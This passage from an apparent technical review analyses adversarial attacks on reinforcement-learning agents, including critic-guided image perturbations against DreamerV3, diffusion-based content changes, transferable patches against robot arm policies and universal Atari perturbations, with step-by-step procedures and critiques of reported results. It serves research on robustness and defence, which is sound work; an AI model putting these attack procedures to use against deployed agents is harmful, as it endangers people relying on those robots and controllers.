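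An attack's success also depends on how the image reaches the model's predictions. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) found that perturbed images could corrupt the encoded state of all four world models it tested. Attacks on the predicted dynamics failed only against r2Dreamer, whose dynamics predictor receives no direct input from the image.

### A small set of directions taken from the critic

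In *CIVA* (critic-induced value-subspace attack), Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attack DreamerV3 through its critic. The attack searches only 32 directions in the 12,288-dimensional space of 64 × 64 images with three colour channels.

To find those directions, the attacker runs the agent without interference. After 200 steps, the attacker computes a perturbation for each of 600 frames, using eight steps of projected gradient descent to lower the critic's output. Singular value decomposition then finds the pixel pattern that best accounts for all 600 perturbations, then the best pattern at right angles to the first, and so on. Across the three tasks, 28 to 40 patterns accounted for 95 per cent of the perturbations' squared size, and the attack keeps 32.

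During the attack, each perturbation is a weighted sum of these fixed patterns. For each new frame, the attacker does the following:

1. Start from the 32 weights used for the previous frame.
2. Compute the critic's gradient at the pixels and take its dot product with each pattern, which gives the gradient with respect to the weights.
3. Take a step that lowers the critic's output, clip the resulting perturbation to the pixel budget, and repeat until eight steps are complete.
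4. Average the weights, with 75 per cent from the previous frame and 25 per cent from the new result.
5. Add up the weighted patterns, clip the sum again, and add it to the image.

DreamerV3's critic assigns probabilities to a series of value bins. The attack lowers the average bin number rather than the average value. The two usually fall together, but the average value can rise while the average bin number falls. For example, three bins could stand for values of 0, 1 and 10, with all the probability in the middle bin. Moving 60 per cent of it to the first bin and 40 per cent to the third lowers the average bin number from 2 to 1.8 but raises the average value from 1 to 4.

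The attacker needs the weights of the encoder, world model and critic, as well as episodes of the agent's normal behaviour. The attacker can change only the current image and can't use future ones. The L-infinity budget is 24/255, about 9 per cent of the brightness range. This is 94 times the 0.001 budget in Huang and colleagues' Atari attacks.

Wang and colleagues compared CIVA with five other attacks, MAD, PA-AD, DAPGD, UAP-RL and Illusory, on three tasks: making a two-legged robot walk, playing Pong, and surviving in the open-ended game Crafter. DAPGD, like MAD, is designed to change the agent's action probabilities. UAP-RL adds one fixed pattern to every image, and Illusory is designed to lower Q while keeping the image plausible. The table gives the agent's reward, which the paper describes as the mean of five episodes.

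| Attack | Walker walk | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 21 | 10.1 |
| MAD | 935 | 7 | 8.1 |
| UAP-RL | 731 | 18 | 7.1 |
| PA-AD | 787 | 17 | 8.1 |
| Illusory | 795 | 16 | 8.1 |
| DAPGD | 773 | 19 | 9.1 |
| CIVA | 704 | 3 | 7.1 |

CIVA did the most damage on Walker walk and Pong and tied with the fixed pattern on Crafter. The attacks began at step 200 of 1,000. If the walker earns reward evenly over the episode, CIVA reduced the reward it could have earned during the attack by about a third. But the fixed pattern did 89 per cent as much damage on Walker walk without computing any gradients during the episode.

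The paper doesn't report how much scores varied between episodes. It also gives no result for plain random noise, which is a serious omission with such a large budget. Every Pong score is a whole number and every Crafter score ends in .1, which would be unlikely for averages of five different episodes. The episodes may have been identical, or the table may show single runs.

The rival attacks may also have been weaker than they should be. As printed, MAD and DAPGD start from the true image, where their objectives have zero gradient, so they could have left it only through rounding errors or an unreported random start. The printed update for Illusory would raise Q instead of lowering it. In the paper's version of PA-AD, the trained attacker chooses the whole perturbation, whereas in the original it chooses only a direction in which to perturb the policy.

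*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that stronger attacks on DreamerV3 are possible without CIVA's subspace. Its program searches over several known attacks and their settings, and achieved an average normalised reward drop of 0.682 on 20 control tasks, while CIVA's drop on Walker walk was 0.26. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the search also chooses the perturbation budget.

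### Do the critic's directions matter?

Wang and colleagues tested four variants of CIVA on Walker walk. In the next table, the change in actions is the KL divergence between the action distributions with and without the attack. Image similarity is a standard measure that equals 1 for identical images.

| Version | Reward | Change in actions | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIVA | 704 | 1.130 | 0.710 |
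| 32 random patterns | 887 | 0.058 | 0.612 |
| All pixels, no averaging over time | 832 | 0.730 | 0.908 |
| 32 critic patterns, no averaging over time | 697 | 0.798 | 0.675 |
| Predicted reward in place of the critic | 906 | 1.054 | 0.833 |

The version with random patterns still follows the critic's gradient, but 32 random directions capture only about 5 per cent of the length of a typical gradient in 12,288 dimensions. This attack could barely change the agent's actions, so its failure shows only that an attack needs patterns that affect the agent.

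The two versions without averaging give a better test of the subspace, since one searches all the pixels and the other only the critic's patterns. Restricting the search increased the loss from 120 to 256. The patterns may help by keeping the perturbation consistent from frame to frame, as in the memory example. But the subspace version starts from the previous frame's weights, and the paper doesn't say whether the full-pixel version starts from the previous perturbation. By the printed formulas, a step in the subspace is also about a twentieth as long as a full-pixel step. The full-pixel version left the images closer to the originals, so it may not have used the budget as fully.

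The version based on predicted reward is the most informative. It changed the agent's actions almost as much as full CIVA did, but lowered the agent's reward by 46 points instead of 248. This is fairly good evidence that the critic led the attack to more harmful actions than a prediction of immediate reward did. It doesn't show that the critic's patterns work better than others, because this version differed from full CIVA in both its patterns and the objective it used during the attack. To show that, Wang and colleagues would also have needed to test patterns from the policy's gradients, or smooth patterns chosen without the agent. They ran these tests on only one task.

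They also report that searching the subspace is about ten times faster than searching all the pixels. The method described in the paper doesn't explain this speedup, because each step still has to backpropagate the critic's output to every pixel.

### Changing what the image depicts

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, an attack with no set limit on how much it can change an image's pixels. SHIFT might remove a pedestrian from a car's camera image, or add a car to the road in the Atari game Freeway.

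It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can create a new image by denoising pure noise in steps. Some defences also use diffusion models. They treat the image an agent receives as a noisy version of the true one and use recent history to reconstruct the original before the agent acts. Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that these defences withstand norm-bounded attacks because such attacks leave the content of the image intact. For example, the defence can remove faint noise from an image in which a pedestrian is still visible.

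Their results fit this explanation. A projected-gradient attack reduced a PPO agent's Pong score from 21 to −21, but an agent protected by the diffusion defence DMBP still scored 20.8. In a driving task called Highway, MAD reduced the return from 23.3 to 2.7 without the defence, and from 22.5 to 16.8 with it.

However, the defence may also hide the gradient that the attacker needs. The older attacks took about 0.02 seconds for ten steps, while SHIFT took 0.2 seconds for five diffusion steps, which suggests that the older attacks didn't differentiate through the defence's diffusion model. An attack that did might do more damage within the same budget.

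SHIFT first trains its own diffusion model to generate the next image from the last four images and actions in normal play. During the attack, three influences guide the image as it forms:

- The history keeps the new image consistent with what came before.
- The gradient of Q(s₀, π(s′)), used as in the corrected critic attack, moves the image towards ones that lead to a worse action.
- An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal images, reduces unrealistic details, which it reconstructs poorly.

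The paper's derivation uses the logarithm of Q, which is undefined when Q is negative, but its algorithm uses Q itself.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so its images stay close to reality apart from a few changed objects. SHIFT-I uses the false images the agent has already seen, so the agent follows an imaginary episode that can drift far from the real one. The table gives average returns over ten runs for DQN agents protected by DMBP. The last column is for SHIFT-I with critic guidance on at most a quarter of the steps.

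| Environment | Ordinary DQN, no attack | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I | SHIFT-I, 25% guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 | −20.2 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 240 | 0 | 80 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −184.8 | −302.0 | −256.2 |
| AirSim driving | 40.3 | 20.8 | 6.2 | 9.4 |

SHIFT-I keeps showing false images between the guided steps, so the last column doesn't describe an occasional attack. On Freeway, less guidance did more damage. An agent that sees an imaginary game can't respond to the real one, so it may lose whether or not the critic guides the images. An imaginary episode without critic guidance would test this, but the paper doesn't report one.

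There is better evidence that the critic helps in SHIFT-O. On Freeway, against another diffusion defence called DP-DQN, rotating the image by one degree changed 26.9 per cent of the agent's actions and left a return of 27.2. SHIFT-O changed 22.8 per cent but left a return of 21.8, so the actions it changed were probably more important. Norm-bounded attacks with budgets of up to 15/255 left returns between 28.5 and 30.8.

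SHIFT-O's images were also very close to the true ones, with an average similarity score of 0.999 in that test. A high score is weak evidence of safety, since a missing pedestrian may occupy only a small part of the image.

Sun, Liu and colleagues call SHIFT policy-agnostic because an attacker can use the same diffusion model against different agents in one environment. The guidance still requires each victim's policy and Q function, and the attacker has to train a new diffusion model for each environment.

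## Whether a perturbation works on other policies

Most attacks in the previous sections differentiate the victim's policy. An attacker without access to that policy's weights can use a surrogate instead. How well this works depends largely on how closely the two models' gradients agree.

### How closely the gradients must agree

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the condition for classifiers, but the argument applies to any function the attacker wants to raise, including minus the value. Call that function the loss. Let g be its gradient for the victim and ĝ its gradient for the surrogate. Under an L2 budget ε, the attacker's best step on the surrogate is

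d = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂.

To first order, this step raises the victim's loss by

g · d = c ε ‖g‖₂, where c = (g · ĝ) / (‖g‖₂ ‖ĝ‖₂).

The number c is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A step along the victim's own gradient would raise the loss by ε‖g‖₂, so the transferred step has c times that effect.

If the cosine c between the two gradients is 0.3, they are 73 degrees apart, but the transferred step still has 30 per cent of the full effect. A budget 3.3 times as large would make up the difference if the loss stayed linear. A random direction in n dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√n, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. For an image with 10,000 inputs, that cosine is about 0.01, so even this rather poor surrogate is about 30 times better than a random direction. Hopper has only 11 inputs, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.3, and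 the surrogate's only advantage is that it gets the sign right.

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient ĝ. If those signs are correct for inputs that make up a share p of ‖g‖₁, where g is the target's gradient, the transferred step has 2p − 1 times the full effect. Reaching 30 per cent of the full effect therefore requires correct signs for inputs that make up 65 per cent of ‖g‖₁.

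The cosine doesn't determine the damage by itself, because some victims are more sensitive than others. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, searched for small changes to a robot's true state that would make it violate a safety condition. With the same budget on HalfCheetah, 4.7 per cent of their attempts succeeded against a PPO agent and 14.5 per cent against an agent trained with ACKTR, another actor-critic algorithm. The search used Bayesian optimisation instead of gradients, but the same differences in sensitivity would affect a transferred perturbation.

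The cosine between the surrogate's and victim's gradients can also change during an attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that the gradients of two image classifiers may become less similar as the attacker takes more steps, so later steps may work better on the surrogate than on the victim. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), classifiers with more similar gradients were more vulnerable to each other's perturbations. But in many cases the gradients stayed similar after transfer had peaked, so something else must also affect transfer.

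### Why a critic may not describe another policy

A value function gives the return of one policy. Suppose a robot stands in front of a building, and its goal is directly behind the building. The route around either side is 10 metres long, and the reward is −1 per metre. Policy A always goes left and policy B always goes right, so both have a return of −10. If an attacker pushes the robot one metre to the right, A has to travel 11 metres and B only 9. The two value gradients point in opposite directions, so c is −1, and the push that lowers A's return the most raises B's.

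Likewise, an obstacle on the left would delay A but not affect B. Agents may also cope differently with the same obstacle. For example, a Q-learning agent got around the baffles that stopped Chen and colleagues' A3C agents.

If A and B were optimal from every state, each would take the shorter route after a push. They would then have the same value function, because all optimal policies do. Physical perturbations should therefore transfer best between policies that also perform well in states off their usual routes. Equal returns from the usual starting point don't guarantee that they perform well in those states.

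False observations can also fail to transfer between policies because the policies may rely on different inputs. In the earlier one-step example, the reward is 10 − 3u − (a − w)². Suppose the agent now receives two readings of w, w₁ and w₂. Policy A chooses a = w₁ + 0.2 and policy B chooses a = w₂ + 0.2. Both earn 9.96 − 3u when the readings are correct. The gradient of Q(s₀, π(s′)) with respect to the two readings is (−0.4, 0) for A and (0, −0.4) for B, so c is 0. Raising w₁ by 0.5 lowers A's reward by 0.45 and leaves B's unchanged.

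The episode here ends after one action, so the two policies have the same Q function, and a perfect critic for A would also be perfect for B. The perturbation fails to transfer because the policies' Jacobians differ. In longer tasks, their Q functions can differ as well.

### Transfer between Atari agents

Huang and colleagues tested transfer on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, they trained five policies from different random starting weights with each of three algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C. They kept up to three of the best from each group and tested every pairing of surrogate and victim. They used L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets. Under the L1 budget, the absolute changes to d inputs could total at most εd.

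Perturbations reduced the score most when they were computed on the victim itself, less when they came from another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least when they came from a policy trained with a different algorithm. Even these last perturbations reduced the score significantly in most games, especially when ε was large. Huang and colleagues reported the reductions only as curves.

Under the L1 budget, changing the algorithm used to train the policy usually made little difference to how well a perturbation worked. With ε at 0.001 and 28,224 inputs, this budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 input values from black to white. In one Pong example, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one. Such perturbations may transfer because any agent that plays Pong well has to respond to the ball.

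Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, studied DQN agents on their own version of Pong. At intervals during training, they computed perturbations for 100 stored observations, using the fast gradient sign method and a second method that changes selected pixels. More than 70 per cent of the perturbations also affected a second Q network, which had a similar architecture and had learned from the same stored experience. It was therefore probably a closer match than most attackers could obtain.

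They then attacked an agent while it was still learning:

1. Train a DQN agent to lose at Pong, by rewarding it with the negative of the game score.
2. Train a surrogate DQN on the observations, actions and rewards of the victim.
3. At each step, find a perturbation that makes the surrogate choose the action that the losing agent would take.
4. Show the perturbed observation to the victim, which then learns from it.

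The victim's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked agent, and the victim kept losing. This shows that a surrogate can guide an attack on an agent that is still training, but it doesn't measure how well perturbations transfer to one that has finished training.

The attacks in both papers used losses based on action probabilities or the outputs of a Q network, and the gradients of these losses can be quite different from the gradient of V. In the one-step example, the term −3u lowers the Q value of every action equally, so it changes the gradient of V but cancels out when the attacker compares actions. The Atari results are therefore only indirect evidence about value gradients.

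Other Atari results suggest that agents share some weaknesses even when their training differs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) found that perturbations computed on ordinary agents also hurt agents trained to resist attacks, although its examples include agents trained on different games.

### Following an estimate of the victim's value

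The closest published test of a value gradient in a transfer attack is by Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker can't use the environment or read the victim's weights, but can record what the victim sees and sometimes its actions or rewards. They compared four sources of gradients:

- A surrogate agent trained in the same environment, as a baseline with more access
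- An "imitator", which predicts the victim's action
- An "assessor", which predicts the victim's discounted return, and so estimates V
- A "psychic", which predicts the next frame from the observations alone

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked through the assessor by treating its own output plus a small constant k as the correct answer and perturbing the observation to raise the prediction error. At the true observation, the gradient of that error is a positive multiple of −k∇V(s). If k is positive, a single step therefore lowers V(s′), which is the same objective that Zhang and colleagues used against PPO.

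The tests covered DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest at five perturbation strengths, with results averaged over ten episodes. Attacks using the imitator did about as much damage as those using the surrogate agent. Attacks using the assessor also worked, but they generally needed stronger perturbations to do the same damage.

Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that returns are hard to predict because rewards are rare and variable. The objective may be another cause, since lowering V(s′) doesn't directly make the victim choose a worse action. Their maps of influential pixels fit this explanation. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the assessor depended less on the submarine and more on the objects around it that could bring future reward.

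The psychic's success makes the assessor's success harder to interpret. The psychic had no information about actions or rewards, yet its perturbations also lowered the agents' performance, and in Breakout they were about as effective as the surrogate's. Some of the transfer must therefore come from visual features that matter for many purposes, such as the position of a ball. An attack through a value network can exploit those features even if the network's value estimates are poor.

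Random noise can't easily explain Inkawhich and colleagues' results. They found that small uniform noise badly affected ordinary agents, so they attacked only agents trained to tolerate it. Huang and colleagues report no comparison with noise, so their agents' sensitivity to noise may account for part of the transfer they observed.

The assessor's success is evidence that a value network can guide an attack on a separately trained policy network. It is not evidence that one policy's value function can guide an attack on another policy, because the assessor learned from the victim's own returns.

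### Surrogates in recent attacks

Most recent transfer attacks still copy the policy. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026), the attacker can falsify only the queues reported on one approach to a junction. The attacker fits a surrogate to records of those queues and the signal's responses, then searches for false reports that make the surrogate choose a different phase. These false reports transferred to the real controller, although the attacker never used its weights or rewards.

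Transfer is less reliable in some robot tasks. In experiments by He and colleagues on agents trained with D4PG, a relative of DDPG, the fast gradient sign method worked fairly well in every environment when it used the victim's gradients. It worked much less well when it used a substitute policy's gradients, especially on Humanoid, Pendulum and Walker. They think this happened because the substitute's gradients agreed poorly with the victim's and the perturbations fit the substitute too closely. Inkawhich and colleagues had a similar problem on Atari, where perturbations made with repeated gradient steps and momentum transferred no better than those made with a single step.

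*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) comes closer to a critic attack. The attacker uses recorded demonstrations to learn a surrogate policy, a model of the robot's motion, and a safety constraint. The motion model predicts the next observation for each action, and the constraint scores how unsafe that observation is. The attacker uses the surrogate to find a false observation that would lead to a less safe action. This has the same structure as the gradient of Q(s₀, π(s′)), but the score covers only the next step, not the long-term return.

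*SEBA* (2025), an attack on agents that take images as input, trains a new Q network for the victim. Like the assessor, this network models the victim itself, so the attack doesn't depend on whether a critic transfers.

### One patch against five robot policies

The broadest recent comparison is *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a printed pattern designed for one robot policy would disrupt four others. All five policies control a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. The pattern was designed for FastWAM, a world action model, which combines predicting future scenes with choosing actions. Two of the other policies, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, are also world action models. The remaining two, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀, are vision-language-action models, which map images and instructions to actions.

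The patch is a flat square, 25 centimetres wide, which the attacker places under an object that the robot has to move. Liu, Lin and colleagues adjusted its colours over 8,000 updates to maximise the change in FastWAM's internal representation just before it produces an action. One version maximised the overall change and another only the change in direction, measured by cosine distance. Neither objective used rewards or values, so, as with MAD, the attacker looked for a large change without checking that it was harmful.

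The table gives success rates on the ten long tasks used to design the patches, with 100 trials per entry. Using only these tasks separates the effect of changing the policy from the effect of changing the task.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Overall-change patch | Cosine patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 93% | 42% | 9% | 11% |
| LaWAM | 98% | 82% | 22% | 19% |
| Cosmos Policy | 94% | 68% | 10% | 10% |
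| OpenVLA-OFT | 92% | 71% | 12% | 10% |
| π₀ | 85% | 44% | 3% | 7% |

The cosine patch worked about as well on all four victim policies as on FastWAM. It lowered FastWAM's success rate by 82 percentage points and the victims' rates by 78 to 84 points.

The random patch alone caused much of the drop in FastWAM's and π₀'s success rates, so it is the better baseline. The cosine patch removed 74 per cent of the successes FastWAM still had under the random patch, and between 77 and 86 per cent of those the victims still had. With 100 trials per entry, these differences are too small to show that the cosine patch worked better on the victims, but there is no sign that it worked worse.

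The cosine patch's effect varied more between policies when averaged over all four groups of tasks, three of which played no part in its design. It reduced FastWAM's average success rate by 63 percentage points, compared with 67 for π₀, 62 for LaWAM, 60 for Cosmos Policy and 46 for OpenVLA-OFT.

The patch's placement explains part of its effect on other policies. When Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the cosine patch from under the object to one of three fixed positions on the table, the policies' average success rates rose from between 26 and 50 per cent to between 50.5 and 91 per cent. Every policy has to locate the object it is about to pick up, much as every Pong agent has to track the ball. The pattern also matters, because the random patch did less damage in the same place. The policies may have learned similar features because they perform the same benchmark tasks and have probably trained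 on similar demonstrations.

A method that works on many policies doesn't necessarily produce perturbations that transfer between them. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, call their patch attack model-agnostic because it doesn't depend on the design of the policy or robot. The attack still needs the weights of the encoders that process the images and instructions. Liu, Lin and colleagues used no weights or gradients from the policies they attacked, so theirs is a stronger test of transfer.

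### What a direct test would compare

A researcher could test whether value gradients transfer by training several policies on the same task, with different starting weights and algorithms, each with its own Q critic. The attack through Q(s₀, π(s′)) uses both a policy and a critic, so the researcher can replace each one separately.

| Policy used for the gradient | Critic used for the gradient | What the result measures |
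|---|---|---|
| Victim's | Victim's | Damage with full access |
| Victim's | Another policy's | Whether the critic transfers |
| Another policy's | Victim's | Whether the policy's response to its inputs transfers |
| Another policy's | The same other policy's | Damage from a complete surrogate |

All four attacks would need the same budget and number of steps. The test would also need random noise at full strength and a surrogate attack that uses only the policy, such as MAD. If MAD transferred just as well, using the surrogate's critic would not improve transfer.

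Suppose the victim's return is 3,000 under noise, 1,000 under the full-access attack and 2,400 under an attack that uses another policy's critic. Relative to noise, the attack with the borrowed critic lowers the return by 600 points and the full-access attack lowers it by 2,000, so the borrowed critic gives 30 per cent of the full-access damage. Comparing this share with the cosine between the gradients would show how well the first-order argument predicts losses over whole episodes.

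The researcher should measure the cosine with the victim's true gradient, measured with rollouts, as well as with its critic's gradient. Suppose the correct gradient is the same for two critics, but each critic adds an error that is as long as the correct gradient and at right angles to both it and the other error. The cosine between the critics' gradients is then 0.5, while the cosine between either one and the correct gradient is 0.71. Comparing only the critics would make transfer look harder than it is. If both critics had the same error, the comparison would make transfer look easier than it is.

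Testing whether a physical perturbation works on other policies requires only value functions. The researcher would push the victim's true state against another policy's value gradient and compare the resulting loss with the loss from pushing it against the victim's own gradient. In the equivalent test on a map, the researcher would place baffles in one agent's gradient band and run another agent through them.

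No published study appears to have made these comparisons. The attack in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs the victim's policy and critic. The paper suggests learning surrogate critics from recorded behaviour and relying on transfer, but only as a possible extension.

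## Whether a perturbation works on other maps and tasks

Changing the map is a harder test for a value gradient than changing the policy, because the values an agent learns depend on the positions of the goal and walls and on the agent's route, all of which can differ between maps.

### One corridor with two possible goals

An agent moves along a corridor of cells numbered from x = 0 to x = 10, and V is 0.9^d at d steps from the goal. V is therefore 0.9^(10−x) when the goal is at the right end and 0.9^x when it is at the left end.

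| Cell | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, goal at the right end | 0.349 | 0.430 | 0.590 | 0.810 | 1 |
| V, goal at the left end | 1 | 0.810 | 0.590 | 0.430 | 0.349 |

If we treat x as continuous, the slope is 0.105V with the goal on the right and −0.105V with the goal on the left. Moving the goal from one side to the other therefore reverses the gradient in every cell, even in cell 5, where the two values are equal. Pushing the agent from cell 5 to cell 4 lowers its value from 0.590 to 0.531 if the goal is on the right, but raises it to 0.656 if the goal is on the left. The cosine between the two gradients is −1, which is the worst case for transfer.

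An obstacle is less sensitive to this reversal because it can block the agent even when the gradients are opposite, as long as both routes pass through its location. If the agent has to cross the whole corridor, a wall between cells 7 and 8 stops it in either direction. If it starts in cell 5, the wall matters only when the goal is on the right.

### Opening a second gap

The useful place for an obstacle can also change while the goal stays fixed. Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) on a grid, the goal is at (10, 0), and a wall fills the column x = 5 except for a gap at y = 6. The shortest route goes up to the gap and back down, which takes 22 steps, so the value at the start is 0.9²², or 0.098. A second gap at y = 1 shortens the route to 12 steps and raises the value to 0.282.

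On the original map, the value at (4, 3), just left of the wall, rises fastest upwards, towards the old gap, and an obstacle in that gap cuts the agent off from the goal. With both gaps open, the value at (4, 3) rises fastest downwards. An obstacle in the old gap then does not lower the value for an agent on the shortest route, but one in the new gap lowers it from 0.282 back to 0.098.

Values to the right of the wall don't change, because an agent there doesn't need either gap. But the agent now enters that area at a different point, so it can take a different route through it.

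All this assumes the agent has learned the new map. An agent trained with only one gap may keep walking to it, and then the old obstacle still works.

### What "any given map" means

Chen and colleagues' gradient-band method takes its values from an agent trained on a given map, and they attack that same agent on that map. They write that the method can generate harmful baffles "for any given map", but for each new map they start again with an agent trained on it.

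The success rates of over 90 per cent therefore show that the method works on many maps, but the paper doesn't test whether a baffle computed for one map works on another.

Some baffles might still work on other maps. The paper lists individual attacks on four 20 × 20 maps, and on the three where an agent reached the goal, the goal was in the same corner, (19, 19). If the start was also fixed, the values on all these maps would rise in roughly the same direction, and a baffle across the middle could block many of the routes. One could test this by placing baffles from one map at the same coordinates on others and comparing them with random baffles of the same length.

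### What two maps would have to share

A perturbation may work on several maps if they share a local layout. For example, if every warehouse has the same narrow approach to its loading bay, an obstacle there lies on the route in all of them. The attacker would have to position it relative to the loading bay, not at fixed coordinates.

A single policy can also take the map as an input and train on many maps. Its critic could then estimate values for a new map without further training, so the attacker could trace a new gradient band immediately. The attacker would still have to move the obstacle to fit the new route, but a weakness in the policy could carry over from one map to another. If the policy had never learned to back out of a U-shaped dead end, an attacker could build one across its route on any map.

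A critic may be a poor guide on new levels even when the policy performs well. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two levels of Ninja, a game that generates its levels automatically. The opening screens show the same arrangement of objects, and the best action in both is to move right. But a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 for the other. The reward for finishing is 10, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the values of the opening screens would be 7.86 and 6.05.

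The agent can't see the rest of the level, so its critic has to identify the level from details such as the background, which is black in the short level and blue in the long one. An attacker who minimises V(s′) might therefore make a black background bluer. This would lower the critic's estimate, even though the background colour has no bearing on which action the policy should take. On an unfamiliar level, the background isn't a reliable guide to the remaining distance, so the critic can't estimate the value accurately.

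Differences in value between actions depend less on the level. A wrong move that delays the agent by two steps lowers the return by 0.16 in the short level and by 0.12 in the long one. These losses differ by only 0.04, while the state values differ by 1.81. An attack through Q(s₀, π(s′)) should therefore be more likely to carry over than one through V(s′), although Raileanu and Fergus don't test attacks. They warn, however, that a policy sharing a network with its critic can pick up the same irrelevant details, and changing the background might then alter its actions.

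### One perturbation for every state

An easier first test of an observation perturbation is whether it works in other states of the same task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* gives a simple model of why it might. Suppose the policy scores each action a as w_a · s, where s is the observation and w_a is a list of weights, and takes the action with the highest score. Adding εw_b to the observation raises the score of action b by ε‖w_b‖² in every state. If the other actions' weights point in sufficiently different directions, their scores rise by less, so a large enough ε makes the agent choose b in every state.

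Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compute such a universal perturbation for Atari agents as follows:

1. Record one episode and keep the states in which the agent's preferences between actions are strongest.
2. For each of these states, check whether the current perturbation already changes the agent's action. If not, add the smallest change that does.
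3. Keep the result within the L-infinity budget, and repeat until the perturbation changes the action in 95 per cent of the states.

With a budget of 0.01, the finished perturbation lowered a DQN agent's score from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 2.1 in Freeway. The fast gradient sign method, which computes a new perturbation for every state, lowered the scores to −21 and 0. Random noise had little effect. Adding the stored perturbation took about 0.03 milliseconds per state, compared with 1.3 for computing a new one in Pong.

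For PPO agents controlling simulated robots, Tekgul and Marchal built the perturbation from the critic instead, looking for one pattern that lowers V(s′) across the recorded states. The perturbation needed a budget of about 0.2 to be effective, several times the budgets that Zhang and colleagues used on the same agents. Tekgul and Marchal attribute this to the objective, since V(s′) can fall without the action getting worse. The search condition printed for this version is also reversed. As written, the search looks for a larger perturbation only after the value has fallen far enough, so it would never start.

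Other universal perturbations use only the policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes CopyCAT, which computes one pattern for each action the attacker may want to cause. According to the survey, stored patterns are less effective than newly computed ones but take very little computation to use. The fixed pattern that nearly matched CIVA on Walker walk also used only the policy. Wang and colleagues say it was trained to change the policy's behaviour as much as possible, averaged over recorded images.

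Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Attack*, give the critic a better role. Their agents navigate simulated buildings by camera, and the attacker adds the same pattern δ to every frame. An agent that sees s + δ behaves like an unattacked agent with a slightly different policy, so δ can be trained in the same way as a policy's weights. The gradient of the agent's return J is

∇J(δ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Q_δ(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s + δ) ],

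where Q_δ is the action-value function under the constant perturbation and the average is over the states and actions of the attacked agent. To lower the return, the attacker moves δ against this gradient.

The formula uses the values of Q_δ but not its gradient, so it avoids errors from critics with accurate values but wrong gradients. Ying and colleagues estimate Q_δ either from the returns of attacked episodes or with the victim's ordinary Q function, which doesn't account for the attack at later steps. Another version uses only whether the agent reached its goal. They recompute the gradient from new attacked episodes after each update, because the perturbation changes which places the agent visits. But their algorithm rescales δ to the full budget only at the end, so the perturbation in those episodes may differ in strength from the final one.

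The reported drops in performance are large for several agents, datasets and scenes. As with the claim about "any given map", success in many scenes shows that the method generalises, but showing that a particular pattern generalises requires computing it in one set of buildings and testing it in another.

### From one Atari game to another

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, by Ezgi Korkmaz, reports a much harder test, in which the perturbation comes from a different game. The agents learned six Atari games with double DQN. The attacker picks a random state from one game, finds a small perturbation that changes the agent's action in that state, and scales it to a fixed Euclidean length. The attacker then adds the perturbation to every state in an episode of another game.

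The perturbation was computed in two ways. The Carlini–Wagner method minimises the Euclidean size of the change. The elastic-net method also penalises the sum of the absolute changes, so it concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels.

The measure of damage is

impact = (clean score − attacked score) / (clean score − worst score),

where the worst score is what the agent gets by always choosing its worst action. In Pong, where scores run from 21 to −21, an attack that leaves a perfect agent with 0 has an impact of 0.5. The table gives averages over ten episodes. The noise has the same Euclidean length as the perturbations.

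| Game under attack | Elastic net, new for each state | Elastic net, one from the same game | Elastic net, one from another game | Carlini–Wagner, one from another game | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
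| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

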